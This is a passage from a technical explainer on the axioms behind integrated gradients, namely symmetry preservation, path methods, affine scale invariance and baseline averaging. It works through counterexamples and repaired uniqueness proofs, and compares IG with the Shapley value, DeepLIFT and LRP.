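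All path methods satisfy dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, because they use only the derivatives of F. They also satisfy completeness if F is smooth enough for its derivatives to account for the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness only required F to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase meets this condition but violates completeness. The function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would attribute nothing to its input. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Common deep networks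 are Lipschitz continuous.

Each ordering of the inputs in the Shapley value also traces a path from x′ to x, along the edges of a box with those two points at opposite corners. IG uses only the straight line between them, which passes through the middle of the box.

### Why the straight line preserves symmetry

Suppose F is differentiable and symmetric in inputs i and j, with xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. The proof has three steps.

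1. At time t, input i has the value x′ᵢ + t(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and input j has the value x′ⱼ + t(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). These are the same number, so the two inputs are equal at every point of the line.
2. At any such point, raise xᵢ by a small amount h, or raise xⱼ by h instead. The two resulting lists differ only in that entries i and j have changed places, so F has the same output for both. Dividing the change in output by h and letting h shrink to zero gives ∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂xⱼ.
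3. The two inputs travel the same distance, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ = xⱼ − x′ⱼ.

Both factors in the formula are therefore the same for i and j, and so IGᵢ = IGⱼ.

The second step works only where the two inputs are equal. The derivative of x₁x₂ is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so at (0.2, 0.7) the output is 3.5 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, even though the function is symmetric.

The earlier example x₁(x₂ + x₃), at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, illustrates the proof. At time t, all three inputs equal t. The derivative for x₁ is x₂ + x₃ = 2t, which averages 1 over the path. The derivatives for x₂ and x₃ are both x₁ = t, which averages 1/2. The attributions are therefore (1, 1/2, 1/2), the same as the Shapley values. The two methods differ for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). IG gives (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) because it uses only the function's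 outputs at the corners of the square, where x₁²x₂ equals x₁x₂.

IG also satisfies relabelling invariance. Renaming the inputs turns the line from x′ to x into the line between the renamed points, so each attribution moves with its input and keeps its value. Both arguments require the derivatives to exist. Lerma and Lucas note that max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so for such functions the attributions depend on how the software handles ties.

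### Computing the integral in steps

In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and to use more steps if they don't.

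For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the derivative at step k is k/m for both inputs, so each share comes to (m + 1)/(2m):

| Steps | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 1.01 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is too high, but the two shares are equal for any number of steps. Sampling orders to estimate the Shapley value can instead keep the total exact while making the shares unequal.

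The steps do not have to be evenly spaced or chosen in advance, as long as the program uses the same points for all inputs. If a program instead drew a separate random time for each input, and happened to draw 0.3 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, it would estimate their shares as 0.3 and 0.8.

### What a curved path does

For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the attributions along a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are areas in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁, which is the area under the path. Likewise, A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂ is the area above it. Together they fill the square, so the attributions add up to F(1, 1) = 1 whatever the path. Lerma and Lucas use this picture to show how a curved path can violate symmetry.

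On the path (t, t²), x₂ lags behind x₁ because t² is smaller than t between 0 and 1. The attributions are

A₁ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · 2t dt = 2/3.

| Path | Area under (x₁) | Area above (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (t, t⁹) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (t, t²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (t, t), the straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

The input that lags behind receives more credit because it mostly changes when the other input is already large. Raising the exponent makes x₂ lag further, and the path approaches the edge path on which x₂ receives all the credit.

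The attributions depend only on the shape of the path. The path (t², t²) starts slowly and speeds up, but it covers the same straight line as (t, t), so it also gives each input 1/2.

A curved path can still give equal shares for a particular function. The path (t, 3t² − 2t³) runs below the diagonal until (1/2, 1/2) and above it afterwards. For x₁x₂, the two deviations cancel, so each input receives 1/2. For (x₁x₂)², which is also symmetric, x₁ receives 4/7 and x₂ receives 3/7. The deviations no longer cancel because this function changes more in the second half of the path.

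### Which paths are fair to every symmetric function

Lerma and Lucas prove that no such cancellation can work for all symmetric functions. Their theorem concerns a smooth path on which inputs i and j start at the same value and end at the same value. The path must be strictly monotonic, which means that each input either rises throughout or falls throughout. Two statements are then equivalent:

- The two inputs are equal at every moment: γᵢ(t) = γⱼ(t) for all t.
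- Inputs i and j receive equal attributions for every function that is symmetric in them, Lipschitz continuous, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

The first statement implies the second by the same proof as for the straight line. At almost every moment the derivatives are equal because the inputs are equal, and the inputs have the same speed because they move together.

For the converse, suppose the two inputs differ at some moment, and that both are rising. Take the longest stretch of time around that moment in which one of them, say i, stays below j. They are equal at both ends of this stretch, at a value p when it begins and q when it ends. Now define a function g of one number that is 0 up to p, rises with slope 1 from p to q, and stays at q − p from there on. The function

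F = g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ)

is symmetric in i and j. Before the stretch both inputs are below p, so F stays at 0. Afterwards both are above q, so F stays at (q − p)². All the credit therefore comes from the stretch itself, where F = (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p). This is the product example again, in a square with sides of length q − p. With xᵢ on the horizontal axis, the path runs above the diagonal for the whole stretch, so the area under it is more than half the square, and input i receives more than input j. A path that ever separates the two inputs is thus unfair to at least one symmetric function.

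Lerma and Lucas adapted this construction from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose function had two conflicting definitions where one input was low and the other high. Lerma and Lucas's printed proof also has two slips. It defines g with the times at which the stretch begins and ends instead of the input values at those times, and its last step leaves out the speeds of the two inputs when it compares the derivatives. Using the values p and q and comparing areas corrects both.

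The theorem requires a monotonic path because a path that turns back can leave the diagonal and still give symmetric inputs equal credit. For example, a path could climb the diagonal to (0.5, 0.5), move out to (0.6, 0.4), return the same way and then continue up the diagonal. The return cancels whatever credit each input gained on the way out, so both inputs receive equal credit for every symmetric function.

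The theorem constrains only inputs with the same endpoints. Take x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 2) with a baseline of zeros. On the curved path (t, t, 2t²), the first two inputs move together and the third starts more slowly. The attributions are (1/2, 1/2, 1), while the straight line gives (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both paths treat x₁ and x₂ equally. Lerma and Lucas themselves stress that the theorem therefore does not make IG the only path method that preserves symmetry.

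### Averaging over several baselines

With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the input keeps the same value along the whole path, so IG gives it zero attribution even if the model relies on its being black. One remedy is to compute IG from several baselines and average the results. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions averaging over a black image and a white one. All pixels within each of these baselines have the same value, so IG gives symmetric pixels of equal brightness equal attributions from either baseline, and their averages are also equal.

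Other sets of baselines contain images in which the two pixels differ. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the average over baselines still preserves symmetry if the baseline values of i and j are exchangeable, which means that swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. If F is symmetric in i and j and xᵢ = xⱼ, then by relabelling invariance the share that i receives from a baseline x′ equals the share that j receives from the swapped baseline Px′. Because x′ and Px′ are equally likely, i and j receive equal shares on average.

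The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows both outcomes:

| Baselines | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The pair of baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) restores equality, although neither baseline does so alone. The pair (0, 0) and (1, 0) fails because it lacks (0, 1), the swapped copy of (1, 0).

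For inputs i and j to receive equal average shares, the baseline distribution has to stay the same when i and j swap values while every other input keeps its own. It is not enough for i and j to take the same baseline values equally often. Consider x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with two equally likely baselines, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Both x₁ and x₂ start at 0 half the time and at 1 half the time. The shares are (0, 1/2, 1/2) from the first baseline and (1, 0, 0) from the second, so the average is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The shares of x₁ and x₂ differ because x₃ starts at the same value as x₂ in both baselines and never at the same value as x₁.

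The best-known method of this kind is expected gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, proposed it to avoid an arbitrary choice of baseline. It averages IG over the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))].

Here E is the average over a random training example x′ and a random time t between 0 and 1. A program draws many such pairs and averages the expression in brackets. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the model's average output over the baselines.

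Erion and colleagues state that expected gradients preserves symmetry because a symmetric function of symmetric functions is symmetric. Sarpong and Commey give a similar reason, that averaging is linear. Neither argument includes a condition on the data, and the claim is false without one. For example, a training set consisting of (0, 0) and (1, 0) produces the shares of 1/4 and 3/4 above. The linearity argument is valid if every training example has the same value for both inputs, but this is rare in real data. Even for the sum x₁ + x₂, each input's share is its value minus its average in the training data, so two equal inputs receive equal shares only if their averages are equal.

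Random noise is a safer source of baselines in this respect. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a common choice, where each baseline is x plus independent Gaussian noise with the same spread for every input. If xᵢ = xⱼ, swapping the two baseline values doesn't change this distribution, so the exact average over baselines preserves symmetry.

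A finite sample of baselines still gives the two inputs different shares by chance. If the model is x₁ + x₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between the shares has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ with 100 baselines, the number Erion and colleagues used for their image attributions. During training they sometimes drew only one baseline per example and relied on the errors averaging out over many steps. Adding a copy of each baseline with the two inputs' values swapped, and using the same random time t for both, makes the shares exactly equal, but the analyst must know in advance which inputs are symmetric.

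## Is integrated gradients the only symmetric path method? The counterexamples and the repaired theorem

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients (IG) is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later authors corrected mistakes in their proof, but the claim is false. Symmetry preservation places no condition on the path when the inputs have unequal values, so a method that uses IG's straight line where the axiom applies and a curve elsewhere also preserves symmetry. The claim becomes true if the attributions must also stay the same when an input changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

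### The two-step argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG in two steps:

1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Together, these statements would make IG the only method with all five properties. The one about path methods came from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, and the one about IG was their own Theorem 1. They also argued informally for the straight line, saying that no simpler path exists.

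They knew of one exception, the Shapley value, which has all five properties but averages over many paths. The statement about path methods must therefore include averages of paths, whereas Theorem 1 covers only single-path methods.

Economists had already found several sets of axioms, each satisfied only by the cost-sharing version of IG. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that the 2017 argument relied on symmetry instead, without citing any of these results.

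### Mistakes in the original proof

The original proof considers a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. As in the later proof by Lerma and Lucas, take a path that separates two inputs, and the longest stretch of time in which one of them, i, stays ahead of the other, j. Both inputs equal a when the stretch begins and b when it ends. Sundararajan and colleagues then define a symmetric test function f:

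- f = 0 if the smaller of xᵢ and xⱼ is at most a
- f = (b − a)² if the larger is at least b
- f = (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a) otherwise

Lerma and Lucas pointed out that the first two cases can conflict. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the point (0.1, 0.9) meets both conditions, so f would have to be both 0 and 0.16.

Many paths never visit such a point, but for some that do, the definition ruins the proof. One such path raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then x₂ from 0 to 1, so a = 0 and b = 1. The function f is 0 along the first edge, where x₂ is 0, and 1 along the second, where x₁ is 1. It jumps at the corner, where the two cases conflict. Along each edge, one input changes without changing f and the other input stays fixed, so both would receive 0. The test function therefore fails to show that this path is unfair, although the product x₁x₂ shows it immediately.

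The proof also leaves out the speeds of the inputs. It gives more credit to the input with the larger derivative of f. But a path method multiplies each derivative by that input's speed, and the input with the smaller derivative may be moving faster.

This happens for x₁x₂ on the path (t, t − t² + t³), where x₂ is less than x₁ between the endpoints. At t = 1/4 the derivatives are about 0.203 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, but x₁ moves at speed 1 and x₂ at about 0.69, so x₁ gains credit at a rate of about 0.203 and x₂ at about 0.172. Over the whole path x₂ still receives more credit, 7/12 compared with 5/12, so the conclusion is correct, but comparing derivatives at each moment cannot prove it.

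### The corrected proof

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed both problems in the appendix to "Four Axiomatic Characterizations", which appeared in its final form in 2025. They keep the stretch from a to b but use a different test function:

F = ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − a²) − ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − b²) + a²

This is the product xᵢxⱼ with a floor at a² and a ceiling at b². It is symmetric and continuous, and it has exactly one value at every point. Before the stretch, both inputs are at most a, so F stays at a². Afterwards both are at least b, so F stays at b². All the credit therefore comes from the stretch itself, where F = xᵢxⱼ. The derivative for each input is the value of the other, so the attributions are

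Aᵢ = ∫ γⱼγᵢ′ dt and Aⱼ = ∫ γᵢγⱼ′ dt.

Since i is ahead throughout the stretch, γᵢ is larger than γⱼ, which gives a chain of inequalities:

Aᵢ = ∫ γⱼγᵢ′ dt < ∫ γᵢγᵢ′ dt = (b² − a²)/2 = ∫ γⱼγⱼ′ dt < ∫ γᵢγⱼ′ dt = Aⱼ

The first and last inequalities each replace γⱼ by the larger γᵢ, which is valid because the path is monotonic and so no speed is negative. The two integrals in the middle are equal because γγ′ is the derivative of γ²/2, so each depends only on the endpoints a and b. The input that is ahead therefore receives less than half of the total change b² − a², and the input behind receives more than half. For the path (t, t²), the chain is 1/3 < 1/2 < 2/3.

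A monotonic path from all zeros to all ones therefore preserves symmetry only if all inputs stay equal along the whole path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write the result as γᵢ = γⱼ = t, but only γᵢ = γⱼ follows from the argument, and the path (t², t²) also satisfies that. The difference doesn't change the attributions, because they don't depend on the speed along the path.

### Paths that bend only where the axiom does not apply

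The corrected proof and Lerma and Lucas's equivalence both cover inputs that start at the same value and end at the same value. But an attribution method has to choose a path for every baseline and input. Symmetry preservation does not require two inputs to move together if their values or baseline values differ.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this freedom to build a counterexample. Their method moves each input along

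γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Each input's exponent is the square of the distance between its baseline value and its actual value. Two inputs with the same baseline value and the same actual value therefore have the same exponent and stay equal along the whole path, so the method preserves symmetry. The path curves when inputs have different distances, because their exponents then differ.

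Take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2). The exponents are 1 and 1/4, so the path is (t, ½t^(1/4)). The attributions are

A₁ = ∫₀¹ ½t^(1/4) dt = 0.4 and A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · ⅛t^(−3/4) dt = 0.1.

IG gives 0.25 to each input. Both methods distribute the full output of 0.5. The other method's result of (0.4, 0.1) does not violate symmetry preservation, because the input values 1 and 1/2 are unequal. At (1, 1), the exponents are equal and both methods give (1/2, 1/2).

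Requiring relabelling invariance does not exclude the method either. The formula is the same for every input, so at (1/2, 1) the attributions swap to (0.1, 0.4). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that a stronger symmetry axiom, which covers unequal values, still allows path methods other than IG.

Lerma and Lucas had published the first counterexample in 2021. For each input, they add t(t − 1)·((p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²), multiplied by the sign of that input's change, to the straight line between two points p and q. The term vanishes when the two inputs have equal starting values and equal final values. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), their path is (¾t + ¼t², ¼t + ¼t²), which attributes 11/48 ≈ 0.229 to x₁ and 13/48 ≈ 0.271 to x₂. The path with the exponents instead gives x₁ the larger share.

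Some of the paths that Lerma and Lucas call monotonic are not. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), for example, the first input follows 4t² − 3t, which falls to about −0.56 before it rises to 1. The path with the exponents is monotonic, because a positive power of t always rises from 0 to 1.

Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it in place of IG. It still refutes the theorem that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

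### Affine scale invariance repairs the claim

The bent path's attributions depend on the units of the inputs, a defect unrelated to symmetry. Suppose x₂ is a length of half a metre. If the analyst measures it in half-metres, its value is z₂ = 1 and the same model becomes ½x₁z₂. Both inputs now travel a distance of 1, so the path is straight and the attributions are (0.25, 0.25), whereas in metres they were (0.4, 0.1).

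Affine scale invariance excludes such methods. An affine change of one input replaces xᵢ by cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero, as in a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If T is this conversion, then F∘T⁻¹ is the model that takes the converted input, turns it back into the old units and applies F. The axiom requires

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹).

IG satisfies it because converting an input's units multiplies the distance from the baseline by c and divides the derivative by c. For example, suppose a model's output rises by 0.01 for each degree Fahrenheit, and the temperature rises from 50 °F at the baseline to 68 °F. The attribution is 18 × 0.01 = 0.18. In Celsius, the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C and the output rises by 0.018 per degree, so the attribution is 10 × 0.018 = 0.18.

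Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. The theorem covers smooth models and networks with ReLU and max functions, wherever IG exists. For a baseline and input that differ in every entry, the proof goes as follows:

1. Rescale each input to Tᵢ(z) = (z − x′ᵢ)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The baseline becomes all zeros and the input becomes all ones, so all inputs now have the same endpoints.
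2. By the corrected proof, symmetry preservation forces the path between these two points to be the straight line.
3. Convert back to the original units. The line becomes x′ + t(x − x′), which is the path of IG. By affine scale invariance, the attributions are the same as before the conversion.

If an input equals its baseline value, a monotonic path cannot change it, so it receives zero attribution, as it does under IG.

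The rescaled model does not have to be symmetric. A path method's path depends only on the baseline and the input, so a single symmetric test function can rule out a curved path for all functions. The theorem therefore does not apply to methods whose path depends on the model.

The two axioms do separate jobs. Affine scale invariance requires the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, apart from stretching. Symmetry preservation requires the shape to be straight in the one case that determines all the others. Three path methods for x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) show the difference:

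| Path | Shares at (1, 1) | Shares at (1, 1/2) | Preserves symmetry | Affine scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | yes | yes |
| (t, t²), stretched to fit the endpoints | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/6, 1/3) | no | yes |
| Exponents that depend on distance | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.4, 0.1) | yes | no |

Halving x₂ has the same effect as halving the whole function, so affine scale invariance requires both shares to halve from (1, 1) to (1, 1/2). They do in the first two rows but not in the third.

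### Why the cost-sharing theorem did not transfer

The repaired theorem only compares path methods with each other. It does not explain why an attribution method should use a path at all, which was the purpose of the theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues took from cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues found in 2022 that this theorem relies on assumptions that deep networks do not meet:

| | Cost sharing | Image classification |
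|---|---|---|
| Function | never falls when an input rises | can rise or fall |
| Smoothness | continuous derivatives | continuous, but may have kinks |
| Baseline | zero | any image |
| Attributions | never negative | positive or negative |

Without the ban on negative attributions, the four basic axioms allow methods that are not averages of monotone paths. One such method doubles the attributions from raising x₁ first and subtracts those from raising x₂ first. The weights 2 and −1 sum to 1, so completeness still holds. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold too. But for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the result is 2·(0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The first input receives a negative share even though raising it never lowers the output.

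Requiring symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance would not prevent this, because twice IG minus the Shapley value satisfies both, along with the four basic axioms. For x₁⁹x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (0.9, 0.1) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), so the combination gives (1.3, −0.3).

Banning all negative attributions would be too strict for deep networks, since a pixel can lower a score. Lundstrom and colleagues instead propose non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions only when the output never falls along any monotonic path from the baseline to the input. Both combinations above violate this axiom.

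Adding non-decreasing positivity to the axioms repairs the path theorem for averages of paths. For real analytic functions (a class of smooth functions), a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and can depend on the baseline and the input but not on the model. A second theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that the method is defined for these networks and its paths spend almost no time at kinks, where the gradient is undefined.

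The four axioms allow a large family of methods. IG puts all the weight on the straight line, the Shapley value divides it equally among the n! orders of the inputs, and a fixed-order method puts it all on one order. Symmetry preservation rules out the fixed-order method, but both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance allow IG, the Shapley value, and any mixture of the two. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (2/3, 1/3), the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2), and an equal mixture gives (7/12, 5/12).

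Singling out IG therefore requires considering only methods that use a single path, and fairness between inputs does not justify that restriction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it on the grounds that a single path requires the least computation. This is a good reason for an image with thousands of pixels, but a weak one for a model with five inputs, where the exact Shapley value requires only 32 evaluations.

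Lundstrom and colleagues also identified problems with two later uniqueness claims. One is in *Attribution in Scale and Space* by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan. The other is Sundararajan and Najmi's argument that IG is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms including proportionality.

### Characterisations that do not use symmetry preservation

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument from proportionality and gave two more characterisations of IG. These three results compare IG with all attribution methods, not only with single-path methods, and none of them lists symmetry preservation among its axioms. All three assume linearity:

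| Main axiom | Other axioms |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | completeness, dummy |
| Credit in proportion to exponents | continuity under Taylor approximation |

*Proportionality* applies when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Each input must then receive a share of the output in proportion to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), the output is 27, so the shares must be 9 and 18. IG gives these shares, but the Shapley value gives 10 and 17.

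When the inputs have equal values, proportionality requires equal shares, as symmetry preservation does for these functions. The Shapley value meets this part of the requirement, so only the part about unequal values can exclude it. That part is also harder to justify. It seems fair to divide a fund's return between two investors in proportion to their investments, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems less natural for machine learning.

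Their proof relies on a 1999 cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin, which only covers functions that never decrease when an input increases. To apply it to other models, they add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, then subtract the linear function's attributions. For example, x₂ − x₁x₂ decreases when x₁ increases. Adding x₁ gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which never decreases when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes (1/2, 1/2) to the new function. Subtracting (1, 0) for the added x₁ leaves (−1/2, 1/2) for the original.

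*Symmetric monotonicity*, which comes from a 1985 article by H. Peyton Young, compares two different inputs, possibly in two different models. If ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then

Aᵢ(x, x′, F)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

Each side is an attribution per unit of change in the input. An input that does not change must receive zero attribution. If the two derivatives are equal everywhere, the axiom applies in both directions, so the attributions per unit must also be equal.

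This settles the case that symmetry preservation leaves open, x₁x₂ at (1, 1/2) with baseline (0, 0). The derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ and the derivative of ½x₂² with respect to x₂ are both x₂. The function ½x₂² depends only on x₂, so dummy and completeness give x₂ its whole output of 1/8. Since x₂ changes by 1/2, its attribution per unit is 1/4. Because the two derivatives are equal, the attribution per unit of x₁ in the product must also be 1/4, and since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is 1/4. Completeness gives the remaining 1/4 to x₂. IG gives the same attributions, but this derivation uses neither a path nor a change of units.

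The full proof repeats this step for functions such as x₁³x₂², moving one factor at a time from one input to another until only one input remains. It then approximates other smooth functions by polynomials. For networks with ReLU and max functions, the method must also satisfy non-decreasing positivity, or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small differences instead of derivatives.

This argument depends on equal treatment, even though symmetry preservation is not one of the axioms. Only the comparison between different inputs singles out IG. Ordinary monotonicity compares the same input in two models, and every monotone path method satisfies it, including those that raise the inputs in a fixed order.

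*Credit in proportion to exponents* applies to products of powers of the inputs' distances from their baseline values. Take (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂) with both inputs 2 above their baselines, so that the output is 2¹⁰¹. The exponents are 100 and 1, so the axiom gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. The Shapley value would give each input half. Linearity extends the rule to polynomials. The continuity axiom extends it to other smooth functions by requiring the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials to approach those for the function.

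This rule gives equal exponents equal credit, so it treats symmetric inputs equally. But it assumes the disputed part of the answer, since anyone who prefers the Shapley value will reject the rule for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the axioms show in which contexts IG is preferable. They do not present any of these results as proof that IG is the best method in general, and they think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

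### Invariance under any change of axes

Affine scale invariance covers changes to the units of each input separately. A stronger requirement also covers changes of axes that mix the inputs, and the straight line is the only path that satisfies it, even without a separate symmetry axiom.

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). We can describe each point by the sum u = x₁ + x₂ and the difference v = x₁ − x₂ instead of by x₁ and x₂. Between the baseline and the input, u rises from 0 to 2, while v is 0 at both ends. If the method must use monotonic paths whichever axes we choose, v must stay at 0, because any change would have to be reversed. So x₁ and x₂ stay equal along the whole path, and the path is the straight line.

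The same argument works for any baseline and input if we choose axes so that one of them points from the baseline to the input. Only the coordinate on that axis differs between the two, so a monotonic path has to keep all the others fixed.

Unlike affine scale invariance, this requirement also excludes the Shapley value. For example, the function uv² is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Whether x₁ or x₂ is raised first, changes in u receive a total credit of 2/3 and changes in v receive −2/3. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives v −2/3, even though v has the same value at the baseline and the input. The straight-line path gives v zero because v stays constant along it.

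Swapping two inputs is a change of axes, so the requirement includes relabelling invariance, from which symmetry preservation follows. Whether the rest of the requirement is reasonable depends on the inputs. Inside a neural network, the activations of a layer form a vector, and there may be no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. But if the inputs are a patient's age and blood pressure, their sum has no medical meaning, so an analyst has little reason to require that the method treat it as an input.

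## Methods whose answer depends on how the model is built: DeepLIFT, LRP, decision trees and tied maxima

The Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) use only the function F, so they give the same attributions for every network that computes it. Other popular methods also use the intermediate steps of the computation, so they may give symmetric inputs unequal shares if the network processes those inputs differently.

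### Passing scores back from the output

A neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the total. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT assign a score to the output neuron and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. This takes a single backward pass, whereas IG calculates a gradient at every step along its path.

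Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes its basic version, in which the output neuron's score, or relevance, is the output itself. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions (weight times activation). The basic rule divides each contribution by the neuron's total including the bias, so the bias absorbs part of the relevance. Another common rule, written α=1, β=0, counts only positive contributions. Implementations often leave out the bias as well, so that all the relevance reaches the inputs.

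DeepLIFT comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how far each neuron's value changes between the two. It then applies these rules:

- *Linear rule*: in a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its own change.
- *Rescale rule*: a ReLU has a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input.
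- *Chain rule*: to find an input's attribution, multiply the weights and multipliers along each route from the input to the output, add up the routes, and multiply by the input's change.

A DeepLIFT multiplier is like a derivative, but it measures the average slope from the baseline to the input, so the method can assign credit where the derivative is zero.

### One function, two networks

The product x₁x₂ is a poor test for DeepLIFT because the method can violate completeness when a network multiplies activations, as Ancona and colleagues show. A better test is the threshold function F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), with both inputs between 0 and 2. Its output is positive only if the inputs add up to more than 3.

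A direct network computes this formula with one ReLU. A two-step network computes

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 2).

If x₁ is at least 1, the inner ReLU equals x₁ − 1 and the two formulas are identical. If x₁ is less than 1, the inner ReLU is 0, and both outputs are 0 because x₂ is at most 2. The networks therefore agree on all permitted inputs, and the function they compute is symmetric. They would differ if x₂ could exceed 2, but many real inputs, such as pixels, have a fixed range.

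The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 2), where the output is 1. In the direct network, the total x₁ + x₂ − 3 rises by 4, from −3 to 1, while the output rises by 1. The multiplier is 1/4, so DeepLIFT gives each input 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

The two-step network has the following values, where h is the output of the inner ReLU:

| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
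| x₁ − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h + x₂ − 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inner ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2 and the outer one 1/3. DeepLIFT attributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 to x₁ and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to x₂.

The α=1, β=0 rule, with biases left out, gives the same result. In the direct network, the two inputs each contribute 2 to the total, so they share the relevance equally. In the two-step network, h contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, so h receives 1/3 of the relevance and passes it all to x₁.

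IG moves both inputs along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The output starts to rise three quarters of the way along, and from there the derivative is 1 for each input. Each input therefore receives 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 in both networks.

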